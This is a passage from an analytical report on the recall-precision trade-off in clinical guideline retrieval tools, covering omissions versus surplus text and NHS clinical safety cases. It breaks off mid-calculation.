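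These precision figures are probably too low, because other useful passages don't count as correct in the test. The recall figures are probably higher than they would be in real use. GPT-4.1-Nano wrote each question from the passage that then counted as correct, so the two are likely to share vocabulary. Lewis and colleagues also found that most misses came from questions that weren't specific enough, which doctors on a ward often ask.

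Ten passages from this collection total about 2,800 words on average. A doctor is unlikely to read that much to find one dose, but in this tool a model reads the passages and writes a short answer.

The same paper reports a "context precision" of 1 with ten passages shown, which looks impossible beside a ceiling of 10 percent. That figure comes from a separate set of 70 questions, and it uses a different measure. Lewis and colleagues describe it as the proportion of retrieved passages that are relevant, and an older Ragas page on the measure has nearly the same description. (Ragas is the evaluation software they used.) But the formula, which Ragas' *Context Precision* also gives, rewards good ordering:

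$$\text{context precision} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{precision at } k \times v_k}{\text{relevant passages in the top } K}$$

where v_k is 1 if the passage in position k is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the only relevant passage comes first and nine irrelevant ones follow. Precision at 1 is 1, the other nine terms are zero, and the score is a perfect 1. If the relevant passage comes second, the score drops to 0.5. A perfect score shows that no irrelevant passage ranked above a relevant one. It doesn't show how much surplus text came after.

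Even as a measure of ordering, a score of 1 on all 70 questions is surprising. If the right passage came first only 81 percent of the time, as in the larger test, the chance of it doing so on all 70 questions would be less than one in a million. Either the 70 questions were much easier, or the model that judged relevance also counted passages other than the designated one as relevant.

### Letting the model decide how much to open

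Always retrieving ten documents is a crude rule, and a good model might do better by opening only the ones it needs. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested this with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They generated 3,200 patient cases, each from one of 354 articles, or "monographs", in BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. For each case, the model saw the list of titles, could open any number of monographs up to a cap, and wrote a management plan. The same model, with a separate grading prompt, then graded the plan against the monograph behind the case. The researchers had tuned this grader to physicians' ratings, and it gave the same grade as the physicians for 89 percent of 200 plans.

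When the model could open only one document, it opened the right monograph in 58.3 percent of cases, so precision and recall were both 58.3 percent. With a cap of five documents, recall averaged about 83 percent. With a cap of nine, precision fell to 19.2 percent. Precision would have been at most 11 percent if the model had opened all nine, but it usually stopped before the cap, though it still opened 6.2 documents on average.

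The plans improved much less than recall did. The share that adhered to the guidance rose from 83.1 percent with no monograph to 87.0 percent with one, and levelled off from three onwards. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that the extra monographs draw the model's attention away from the right one, which largely cancels the gain from finding it more often.

The scoring probably overstates the surplus, because it counts only the monograph that produced the case as correct. For a breathless patient, a careful doctor might well look up both asthma and pulmonary embolism. The plateau also describes a model reading the documents, and a doctor given six monographs might get less out of them or stop reading.

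Recall also depended heavily on the kind of question. With a cap of five, it was 97.3 percent for cases about treatment, where the condition is usually known, and 56.1 percent for cases about what the diagnosis might be. The GTN question is about treatment, the easier kind.

### When most of the results are surplus

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that a search can do badly on harder questions. They used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of US medical licensing exams, and split the expert answer to each into the facts an adequate answer must contain. Medical students then checked each of the top 16 retrieved passages against every fact.

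Only 21.8 percent of the passages were relevant, and they covered 40.7 percent of the essential facts. For 31 percent of the questions, none of the 16 passages contained anything useful. For example, a question about whether poison ivy is contagious brought up passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character. Showing more passages raised coverage only slowly and lowered precision, so no cut-off gave both good coverage and good precision.

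A hospital tool should do better than this. Kim and colleagues searched PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and a set of clinical guidelines, and the guidelines made up only about 1 percent of some 55 million entries. A tool restricted to guidelines can't return a Wikipedia entry about a comic-book character. The two models in this part of the study, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are also old, but they didn't affect which passages the search found. The exam questions were harder to match than the patients' questions, with coverage of 27.8 percent compared with 53.6 percent. An exam question may describe a patient whose diagnosis depends on several facts, none of which resembles the wording of the question.

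This fits the weak results for undiagnosed cases in the Gemini test. A guideline tool that does very well on a query like "starting rate of GTN" may do poorly when a doctor describes symptoms and asks what to do, even with the same guidelines and cut-off.

### Moving along the curve or shifting it

Plotting recall against precision at every possible cut-off gives a curve for a tool on a given set of questions. Changing the cut-off moves the tool along its curve, where higher recall usually means lower precision. Changing how the tool ranks text can shift the curve, so that the same amount of retrieved text contains more of what the doctor needs.

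The search by Lewis and colleagues improved in this second way when they added a reranker. Their first stage combines BM25 with embeddings, which are fast because the software can prepare the numbers for each passage in advance. The reranker processes the question and each passage together and gives the passage a new score. This is slower and takes more computation, so it handles only the top 15 passages. It raised recall at the first passage from 69.9 to 81.0 percent without adding text. Recall at 15 stayed at 99.5 percent because the reranker only reorders those 15 passages.

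Reranking doesn't always help. When *SciRet* (2026) applied a reranker trained on general web searches to a collection of scientific papers, precision among the first five results fell from 0.600 to 0.404. The tool showed as much text as before, but less of it was relevant, so the curve had shifted the wrong way. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reranking raised precision by 4.3 points and lowered recall by 3.5 points on 250 biomedical questions, which looks more like a move along the curve.

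A language model can also choose which sections to retrieve. In the study of quotations from four American guidelines, Zhang and colleagues compared keyword search and embeddings with models that picked sections by reading short summaries. The table gives the share of 222 questions for which each method returned the section the question was based on.

| Method | Sections returned | Correct section found |
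|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 5 | 72.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 80.6% |
| Embeddings | 5 | 79.7% |
| Embeddings | 10 | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 3.3 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.9 | 93.2% |

Retrieving ten sections instead of five with embeddings trades precision for recall. Claude Sonnet 5 improved on this tradeoff, finding more of the correct sections than embeddings did with ten while returning fewer than four. The results for GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, show that using a language model isn't enough by itself to get this improvement.

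The size of the shift is less certain because the comparison favours the models. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the section summaries and the test questions, so the two may emphasise the same points. The embeddings came from a small model, and for very long sections the software averaged several embeddings into one, which tends to blur the details. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a reranker. A stronger conventional search would probably have narrowed the gap.

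Kim and colleagues tried two changes to fix their search. First, they had the model answer the question without sources, then searched with that answer instead of the question, much like the draft-first strategy in *SafeLLM*. Second, they trained a small model on their experts' judgments to decide whether a passage was relevant. This filter checked the top 256 passages, and the tool kept the highest-ranked ones that passed.

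On 27 published clinical cases, the changes raised precision among the first eight passages from 41.7 to 53.7 percent and coverage of the essential facts from 33.6 to 41.1 percent. Both improved because the filter could discard surplus passages near the top and replace them with relevant ones from much further down. But most of the essential facts were still missing. The number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six, though that difference means little with so few cases. One of these failures shows a weakness of the method. The model's first guess for a child's illness was parvovirus, so the search returned text on parvovirus and nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

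### Giving the model the whole guideline

Another way to avoid losing text in the search is to give the model the whole guideline. Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, using a Canadian guideline for children with concussion. GPT-5.2 received each of 52 questions with either the entire guideline or only the three or five highest-scoring recommendations. It then wrote an answer and listed the recommendations it had used.

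| Text given to the model | Recall | Precision | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guideline | 1.000 | 1.000 | 45 s |
| Top 3 recommendations | 0.360 | 1.000 | 25 s |
| Top 5 recommendations | 0.473 | 0.789 | 25 s |

The first row appears to avoid the trade-off, but its reference answers are a weak point. Issaoui and colleagues built them from an earlier chatbot version's answers, adding recommendations that a clinician had marked as missing and removing those marked as wrong. Only one clinician reviewed each question, and the reference omits anything that both the clinician and the earlier chatbot overlooked. The authors acknowledge that the references may partly reflect the earlier answers. The perfect score on both measures for all 52 questions adds to this concern, because clinicians easily disagree about relevance.

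The comparison also understates how well the search performs. If the model cited all three recommendations it received, a recall of 0.36 implies that a typical question needed about eight. The figures for five recommendations also imply about eight. Even a perfect search limited to three recommendations couldn't have exceeded 0.36. The low recall therefore comes mostly from the cut-off, and a test with ten or fifteen recommendations would have been more informative.

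The extra 20 seconds matter on a ward, but the delay may shrink as models get faster. The size of the collection is a bigger obstacle. The 300 NICE guidelines that Lewis and colleagues used contain about 2.9 million words, too many for any model in their study to process at once. A hospital tool would still have to select a guideline first, and it could select the wrong one.

Even with the right document, surplus text can make a model's answer worse. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven models with the full text of the correct monograph and with a condensed version of the relevant section. With the full text, 87.0 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's plans adhered to the guidance, compared with 93.0 percent with the condensed section. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 77.5 and 86.1 percent. The test probably exaggerates the benefit of condensing, because the researchers generated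 the patient cases from the same condensed records. Still, all seven models did better with less text. The researchers' plausible explanation is that a model can pick up advice meant for a different kind of patient, since a full monograph covers many kinds.

### What a second filter loses

Many designs retrieve a lot of text and then use another model to filter it. This can raise precision a great deal, but the filter will sometimes discard relevant text. As with the choice of a guideline, the losses compound, so final recall is the recall of the first stage times the share of the relevant text retrieved that the filter keeps.

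Suppose a search returns 50 passages and includes the one relevant passage 99 percent of the time. A filter then keeps 95 percent of the relevant passages and 10 percent of the irrelevant ones. The doctor now gets about six passages instead of 50. Precision rises from 2 to 16 percent, and recall falls from 99 to 94 percent. Whether the filter is worth using depends on what was in the relevant passages it removed.

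Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, measured such a loss in a chatbot for patients with heart failure and their caregivers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, wrote answers from a patient website, and a second prompt cut them to their most important sentences. After this shortening, a score that measures overlap with the reference answer and penalises length rose by 24 percent, while word recall fell by 13 percent.

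The authors argue that no important clinical detail was lost, because the second prompt required the model to justify its verdict that the answer was still adequate. This is weak evidence, since a model that has wrongly judged a sentence unimportant can also write a reason for leaving it out. No clinician checked the shortened answers, so we can't tell from the study whether the lost words were padding.

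Filters that remove repetition are particularly risky for guidelines. In the biomedical comparison of 250 questions, a method that avoids showing similar passages raised precision by 1.5 points but lowered recall by 11.2 points. Similar passages sometimes held different parts of the same answer. In a guideline, the dose for most adults and the dose for adults with kidney disease may differ by only a few words, so a filter could drop one as a duplicate.

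In a RAG tool, the model that writes the answer also filters the retrieved text, since it condenses thousands of words into a paragraph. Lewis and colleagues had seven clinicians rate the answers to their 70 curated questions. According to the automatic scores, the ten retrieved passages contained everything needed to answer all 70. The clinicians still judged, on average, one of the 70 answers unsafe when GPT-4.1 wrote them and three when O4-Mini did. This was mainly because the answers left out details that the search had apparently found, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening.

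## Is missing text worse than surplus text?

A designer who tells a model to include a line when unsure assumes that a missed line does more harm than an extra one. Roberts and colleagues defend this assumption at length, though they write about tools that search patient records. They warn that omissions "may quite literally be a silent killer" and think discussion of AI errors in medicine focuses too much on invented claims.

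### The case for recall

A tool that summarises a patient's history might mention a penicillin allergy the patient doesn't have. If the summary links to the note that supposedly records the allergy, a doctor can discover the error by opening the note, although Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that few readers check such links. If the summary instead leaves out an allergy the patient does have, there is no link to open, and everything else in the summary may be accurate. The doctor could discover the omission only by reading the whole record, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

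Roberts and colleagues also predict that invented claims will become rare before missed documents do. Language models are improving quickly, while the search they depend on still mostly uses BM25 or embeddings.

Tests on patient records support them. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, put 508 questions to nine models. The answers contained, on average, 28 to 78 percent of the facts in the reference answers, depending on the model and the search method. But in a sample of 50 questions, 99.2 percent of the facts the models stated were faithful to the record. For one patient with upper abdominal pain, a model correctly listed two earlier episodes of pancreatitis linked to alcohol but left out two more recent admissions in which the patient's lipase, an enzyme that rises in pancreatitis, had been normal. A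 doctor who read only this answer might be too quick to diagnose pancreatitis again.

Clinicians don't seem to worry much about omissions. In an ongoing interview study by Roberts, all eight clinicians interviewed so far brought up hallucinations, and none had seriously considered omissions until the interviewer raised them. One likely reason is that hallucinations dominate the public discussion. Another is that a doctor will remember spotting an invented drug but can't remember an omission they never learned of. Once prompted, all eight agreed that omissions were a significant concern, but people often agree with an interviewer, and the sample is small. Roberts and colleagues know of no large study of the harm that omissions cause.

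They go too far in claiming that omissions have no equivalent of the source link. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check AI-written consultation notes against the transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of such a checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a correct note from one with added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was an omission. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the correct ones.

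*OmitEHR* (2026) describes another partial remedy, software that suggests what a summary of a hospital stay may have left out. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. Fifty-six percent of the suggestions were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, and 28 percent according to both. A doctor can check the suggestions against the record, as with a source link, but the list may also be incomplete.

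People may also be better than models at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

### From patient records to short guidelines

Patients in the study by Cahoon and colleagues had a median of 400 notes each, too many for a doctor to read before answering a question. A typical guideline used by the UCLH chatbot takes about four minutes to read in full, and doctors in the UCLH study needed only about 90 seconds to find one and answer three questions from it. Doctors can therefore do a full manual search, but a doctor who did one after every answer would be faster without the chatbot.

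The NICE guidelines that Lewis and colleagues used are about ten times as long and would take about 40 minutes to read, so the argument from patient records applies much better to them. It also applies to short guidelines if the tool has picked the wrong one, because a doctor can read all of the DKA guideline without learning that the patient needed the one on HHS.

Missing text is easier to notice in an answer drawn from a guideline than in a summary of a patient's record. Nobody can tell from a summary that it left out a lung function test from 2019. But most doctors know that advice on a drug usually comes with contraindications, and might notice if an answer contained none. New doctors, who probably need the tool most, are less likely to notice.

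A hospital can also check for omissions in advance, because the same guideline applies to every patient with severe hypertension. If the hospital finds that the tool misses a line about GTN, it can fix the problem for all of them. Each patient's record is different, so checking for text missed from one record would help only that patient.

Another difference is that Roberts and colleagues mostly compare omissions with false claims, while for a tool that prints stored lines the comparison is with surplus text. A source link doesn't help much with surplus text, because a children's dose shown for an adult will still match the guideline. The doctor has to work out from the line, its heading and the patient's details whether it applies. All of these can be in front of the doctor, which isn't possible when the tool never showed the line.

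### Measuring what is missing

To calculate recall, an evaluator needs to know how much relevant text exists, but nobody can read everything in a large collection. The standard solution is pooling, in which several search systems answer the same question and people judge only the top results from each. Evaluators usually treat everything outside this pool as irrelevant.

If the pool contains 40 relevant passages and a tool finds 36 of them, its measured recall is 90 percent. But if the collection holds another 20 relevant passages that no system found, its true recall is 60 percent. This is why Roberts and colleagues say that evaluators can only estimate a rough upper bound on recall when the collection is large enough. *SatIR* (2026), a paper on matching patients to clinical trials, gives the same warning about its recall figures on an older set of labels, because those labels cover only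 the pairs of patients and trials that someone happened to judge.

Pooling can also be unfair to a new kind of search, because the relevant passages that only it finds count as errors. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) tested this on four collections by removing the passages that only one family of search systems had contributed, then ranking the systems again. In total, 19 pairs of systems swapped places, 10 of them on a collection of COVID-19 research. The ranking didn't change on one collection, so the size of the problem depends on how much the systems' results overlap.

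Guideline tools have a similar problem. For *MATRI* (2026), an assistant for maternal health, the developers built 100 test questions with an average of 6.5 passages that directly answer each one. A model labelled only the passages that the developers' search had found. The developers then audited the top ten results of their best system for relevant passages without the right label. That audit can't find relevant passages that the system never returned.

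An incomplete reference answer can also make recall look too low. Cahoon and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 questions they checked had at least one other valid interpretation, with a different correct answer. When they scored each response against whichever answer fitted it best, recall rose by 12 percentage points. Many omissions remained even with this scoring method, which is the most generous one.

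Most of this is avoidable for short guidelines, because someone can label all 47 lines for each question and leave nothing relevant outside the pool. Three questions on each of 100 guidelines would take about 14,000 judgements, which is tedious but possible.

### How much of the harm comes from omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of error in *First, do NOHARM*. They collected 100 cases in which a generalist had asked a specialist for written advice. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The researchers then had 20 LLMs and four clinical RAG tools give advice on the cases. Leaving out an action the panel considered appropriate counted as an error of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one as an error of commission.

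Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the errors that could have caused severe harm. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases had such an error, and the RAG tools had the lowest rates. Giving no advice at all could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

This is strong evidence that incomplete advice is dangerous if a doctor treats it as complete, but weaker evidence about surplus text. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so wasted reading time did not count, and neither did actions they rated as equivocal. The 80 percent figure therefore compares missing advice with bad advice. Wu and colleagues also describe their automatic grader as very strict, because it often scored an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

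In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check 450 AI-written consultation notes. The doctors marked an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

| Error | Total | Major | Share major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or distorted statement | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Omission | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |

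An omission was much less likely to be a major error than a false statement was, but there were so many omissions that they still made up most of the major errors. A designer who treats every omission as potentially serious will therefore overestimate the harm from most of them.

### When should a tool show a line?

If we can put a cost on each kind of error, we can work out when to include a line. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a textbook chapter, derives the general rule. Let p be the probability that a line is relevant, Cs the cost of showing a surplus line and Cm the cost of missing a relevant one. Showing the line has an expected cost of (1 − p)Cs, since it does harm only if the line is surplus. Hiding it has an expected cost of pCm. The tool should show the line when

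$$(1-p)\,C_s < p\,C_m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_m}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is 4 times as bad as a surplus line, the threshold falls to 1/5, or 20 percent. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5 percent, so the tool should show a line even when it is probably irrelevant.

The choice of ratio can completely change what a tool should print. If 4 of a guideline's 47 lines are relevant and the tool can't tell which, each line has about a 9 percent chance of being relevant. The tool should then print the whole guideline if the ratio is 20, and nothing if the ratio is 4.

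The rule can also be run backwards to see what ratio a design implies. In the main retrieval test by Lewis and colleagues, going from one passage to five brought in about 22 surplus passages for each additional correct one. That is worthwhile, taken as a block, only if a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a surplus passage. Going from five to ten requires a ratio of more than 500. (The test counts only one passage per question as correct, so the real ratios are probably lower.)

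To apply the rule, a tool needs accurate probabilities. Gordon and Lenk (1991), in *A utility theoretic examination of the probability ranking principle in information retrieval*, list this among the conditions without which ranking by probability can serve the user poorly. If a tool gives certain lines a 3 percent chance of being relevant but 10 percent of them are relevant, a 5 percent threshold will hide lines that it should show. The line selection built by Ive's group gives no probabilities. An instruction to include a line when unsure lowers the threshold to an unknown level.

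The rule also treats each line separately, which Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, identified as the main weakness of ranking by probability. The UCLH text, for example, gives the starting rate of GTN in milligrams per hour. To set a pump that runs in millilitres per hour, the doctor also needs the line on how to dilute the drug. Either line is much less useful without the other. But if the guideline states the rate twice, missing the second copy does no harm.

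### What surplus text can do

Surplus text takes time to read, and a doctor can act on it by mistake. A guideline may give one dose for most adults and another for patients with kidney disease. If a tool shows both, a doctor in a hurry may prescribe the wrong one.

The chatbot's answer about GTN contains a subtler example. It included surplus blood pressure targets, starting with a fall of at most 20 percent in the first hour. The guideline gives these targets on the condition that the patient doesn't have an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery, which usually calls for a faster and larger reduction. Ive and colleagues' tool printed that condition above the targets. But if a tool retrieved the targets without the condition, the doctor of a patient with a dissection would see a target that could do serious harm. The condition would be irrelevant to the answer if the surplus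 targets weren't included.

Some surplus lines are riskier than others. A section on imaging is unlikely to mislead someone who wants a drug dose, but another dose of the same drug easily could. Searches also rank such lines highly because they resemble the answer.

Readers can also miss errors on the screen when they are able to check them. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe in a simulated system with a built-in drug reference. When a false alert warned against a safe drug, the students left the drug out 64 percent of the time, against 7 percent when there were no alerts. In the same scenarios, the system failed to flag a real prescribing error, which the students missed 78 percent of the time, against 49 percent without alerts. Because both faults occurred together, the false alert may have drawn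 attention away from the real error. A false alert is also more forceful than a surplus line, so these rates are probably too high for guideline text.

Finally, a doctor may not use the relevant text that a tool shows. Wu and colleagues also ran a trial with 101 physicians, who could use GPT-5.4 for some cases. The model often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. Adding everything it suggested to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' actual plans or the model's. The trial doesn't show why they left suggestions out. They may have disagreed with them, thought them too obvious to write down, or overlooked them.

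If length makes overlooking more likely, Cs can't be a fixed number. Each extra line takes some time to read, and it may also make the doctor slightly less likely to notice the relevant lines already on the screen. Let t be the cost of the reading time, R the number of relevant lines shown, and d the drop in the chance of noticing each of them. Then, roughly,

$$C_s = t + R \, d \, C_m$$

The harm from a surplus line, Cs, now includes the added risk of a miss, whose harm is Cm. With 4 relevant lines and a drop of half a percentage point for each, Cs is at least 2 percent of Cm, so the threshold can't fall below about 2 percent, however serious a miss would be. With a drop of 2 points, it can't fall below about 7 percent.

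The drop probably grows as the output gets longer and doctors pay less attention. A tool might reasonably start with a threshold of 5 percent and raise it to 20 percent by the thirtieth line. To set those numbers, a designer would have to measure how often doctors overlook a relevant line in outputs of different lengths.

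## What safety argument depends on the clinician's filtering?

A hospital has to decide whether a guideline tool is safe enough before anyone knows how often its doctors will overlook a line. In England, two NHS standards set out how to make that decision. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use them. Both require a written argument that the system is safe. For a tool that favours recall, the argument has to include a reason why surplus text does no harm, and the reason Ive's group gives is that clinicians will filter it out.

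### Hazard logs and safety cases

Clinical safety assurance starts with a list of hazards, meaning anything about the product that could harm a patient, such as showing a children's dose to a doctor treating an adult. For each hazard, the hazard log records the possible harm, the controls against it and the risk that remains after those controls. The clinical safety case is the argument, based on this log, that the system is safe to release. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case".

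The manufacturer does its analysis first and passes the documents to the hospital. The hospital then assesses the risks of using the product in its own setting and, as the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains, documents how it will manage them day to day. Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with a current professional registration, to lead this work. The split makes sense for a guideline tool because the manufacturer can test whether the software finds the line with the GTN starting rate, but only the hospital can find out whether a doctor on a night shift has time to read the other lines.

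The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018, before hospitals had LLM tools to assess. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately cover the risks of AI. NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in the first half of 2025, and all of them found gaps that included AI governance. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

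NHS bodies must "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty than compliance, although the older NHS England page calls compliance mandatory. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, and the statutory duty became "must comply" in July 2025 and was extended to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

### How strong a control is human checking?

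Safety engineers rank controls by how much they depend on people doing the right thing. The strongest controls eliminate the hazard. Design controls, such as a connector that won't fit the wrong tube, come next. A doctor's filtering belongs in the weakest group, with training, policies and alarms, because these work only if somebody remembers, notices and acts.

A simplified hazard log for a line-selection tool could include the following invented entries, which follow the design of the tools that Ive's group built.

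| Hazard | Control | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a dose | Ordinary code prints stored lines, so the model writes no text | Elimination |
| The tool leaves out a contraindication | The prompt tells the model to include a line when unsure | Design |
| The tool shows a dose meant for other patients | The doctor notices that the line doesn't apply | Human checking |

The strongest control is the one on invented text. The control on omissions, which tells the model to include more lines, is weaker because a model may not follow its prompt. It also moves some of the risk from the software to the doctor, because it makes the hazard in the last row more common.

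That may still be a good trade, but it goes against the order in which manufacturers are supposed to work. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) from the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), states that manufacturers should reduce foreseeable risks primarily through safe design. Human checking can cover what remains, but a manufacturer should first show that it couldn't reasonably have removed more of the surplus text itself.

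The hazard log can also hide how much depends on the clinician. NHS England's template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 Standards Part 6* (2025), by a consultancy that trains safety officers, reports that people's use of these terms varies a great deal. Suppose a team rates the initial risk of surplus text as low because it counts the doctor's professional judgement as an existing control. If the team then adds "users must check that the text applies" as a new control and lowers the rating again, it has counted the doctor's judgement twice without any measurement of how well the doctor filters.

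### The argument as numbered claims

Neither of the papers by Ive and colleagues contains a safety case. But their remarks about verbatim text, recall and precision fit together into one, which we can reconstruct as follows:

1. The text is verbatim. Every line on the screen comes word for word from the guideline.
2. Nothing relevant is missing.
3. Surplus text is harmless, because clinicians filter it out.
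4. Clinicians have the time, the skill and the access to the source that filtering requires.

If all four claims are true, a doctor who uses the tool will end up with the right text and nothing else. The first two claims are about the software and the last two are about people, and the third can be true only if the fourth is.

The fourth claim can't rescue the second, however. Filtering removes text, so even a perfect filter can't restore a missing contraindication.

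### What evidence would each claim need?

The first claim is the easiest to support. A programmer can check automatically that every printed line matches the stored text, and somebody can compare the stored text with the original PDF. The hospital also has to show that the tool holds the current version of each guideline, because a line can match the original exactly and still give a withdrawn dose. Ive and colleagues write that restricting the chatbot to verbatim lines ensured that its responses were clinically safe, but the restriction ensured only that the wording was authentic.

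Testing the second claim requires a large set of realistic questions, worded as doctors would word them, and clinicians from outside the project to mark the relevant lines. The test should cover how the tool chooses a guideline and run each question as many times as the deployed tool would. If a test finds no major omissions in N questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would therefore take about 300 questions with no major omissions, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. The clinicians who rated *SafeLLM* saw 96 answers from line selection.

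One of those answers shows how easily the safety argument comes to depend on the clinician again. The question was when a patient with ureteric colic (pain from passing a kidney stone) can safely go home. The tool gave the discharge criteria but left out the stone's size and position, which were in a separate table. Ive and colleagues call this a minor omission that doesn't compromise safety because the doctor can readily clarify it. A urologist would do so, but a new doctor may not know that stone size is one of the criteria, and nothing on the screen shows that a criterion is missing.

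Testing the third claim requires an experiment in which doctors don't already know the answer and have to choose a treatment. Some would see only the relevant lines, and others would see the same lines among surplus text. The researchers could then count how often each group missed a relevant line or acted on a surplus one. Neither paper includes such a test. Ive and colleagues mostly argue from the content of the surplus text. For instance, they judged that the additions to the answer about whom to call for pancreatitis were clinically relevant and did not detract from decision-making. That is plausible, but the clinicians who rated the answers read at their own pace and had no decision to make.

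To test the fourth claim, somebody has to watch doctors at work and record how long they look at an answer and how often they open the guideline behind it. The group ran both of its studies in simulated conditions, which Ive and colleagues list as a limitation. Their papers also contain some evidence against the claim. Four of the seven doctors in the chatbot study said that the guidelines on the hospital intranet were difficult or time-consuming to reach and navigate. This is a good reason to build the tool, but also a reason to doubt that doctors will check its answers against the source.

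Answer length is another problem for this claim. *SafeLLM* includes a simple baseline that returns whole sections of a guideline, with answers averaging between 174 and 258 words. Ive and colleagues write that this length makes the answers less usable in time-critical settings. On the NICE guidelines, their own line selection averaged between 223 and 441 words, depending on the model, so the same criticism applies to it.

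MHRA's pilot programme also tested a system for monitoring AI devices in hospitals, and at one site the system detected a pattern of over-reliance on the device. MHRA lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and the clinician's level of experience as contributing factors. These are ordinary conditions on a ward, so a hospital can't assume the fourth claim holds just because its doctors are qualified.

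### End-to-end recall

The claims about missing text and about the clinician's reading combine in one number. End-to-end recall is the share of all the relevant text that the clinician notices and uses, after both the tool and the clinician have done their part:

$$\text{end-to-end recall} = r \times u$$

Here r is the tool's recall, and u is the chance that the clinician uses a relevant line once the tool has shown it. The values below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

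| Tool | Tool recall (r) | Chance of use (u) | End-to-end recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everything that might be relevant | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shows a shorter selection | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The tool that misses 8 percent of the relevant text does slightly better in this example because the doctors using it overlook less of what they see. With some other values, it would do worse. A recall of 1.00 isn't enough to show which tool is better, since u probably depends on how much else is on the screen.

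We can also ask how much worse the doctor's reading has to get before the longer output loses its advantage. The longer output is ahead as long as

$$\frac{u_{\text{long}}}{u_{\text{short}}} > \frac{r_{\text{short}}}{r_{\text{long}}}$$

The scores in *SafeLLM* give real values for the right-hand side. On the UCLH guidelines, word recall was 0.83 for copying and 0.94 for line selection, a ratio of 0.88. Line selection stays ahead unless its longer answers make doctors about 12 percent less likely to use a relevant line, for example by lowering u from 0.95 to below 0.84. That is a fairly large margin, since line selection's answers average only 109 words, against 45 for copying. On the NICE guidelines with DeepSeek-V3, the recalls were 0.86 and 0.89, a ratio of 0.97. A fall of only 3 percent in the chance of use would cancel the gain, and line selection's answers are more than three times as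 long as those from copying.

This calculation treats all relevant words as equally important, but they aren't. In *SafeLLM*, the raters found many more major omissions when the model had to be brief, so the few extra words must sometimes have been critical. The calculation also treats a line the doctor overlooks as no better than a line the tool never showed. But an overlooked line is still on the screen, where the doctor may see it on a second look or a nurse may point it out. So if two tools have the same end-to-end recall, there is some reason to prefer the one that shows more.

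### How many surplus lines, and how much risk?

End-to-end recall ignores the other danger, that the doctor acts on a surplus line. The number of such lines follows from precision. If a tool shows n relevant lines at a precision of P, it shows n/P lines in total, and the number of surplus lines is

$$\frac{n}{P} - n = \frac{n(1-P)}{P}$$

The UCLH chatbot had an average precision of 0.43 and a low of 0.10, on the hot swollen joint. For a question with 4 relevant lines, it would return about 5 irrelevant lines at average precision and 36 at the lowest.

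Suppose that the doctor has a 1 percent chance of wrongly acting on each surplus line. This figure is also illustrative, and far below the effect of the false alerts in the prescribing experiment with medical students. If each line is an independent chance to go wrong, the probability of at least one error is

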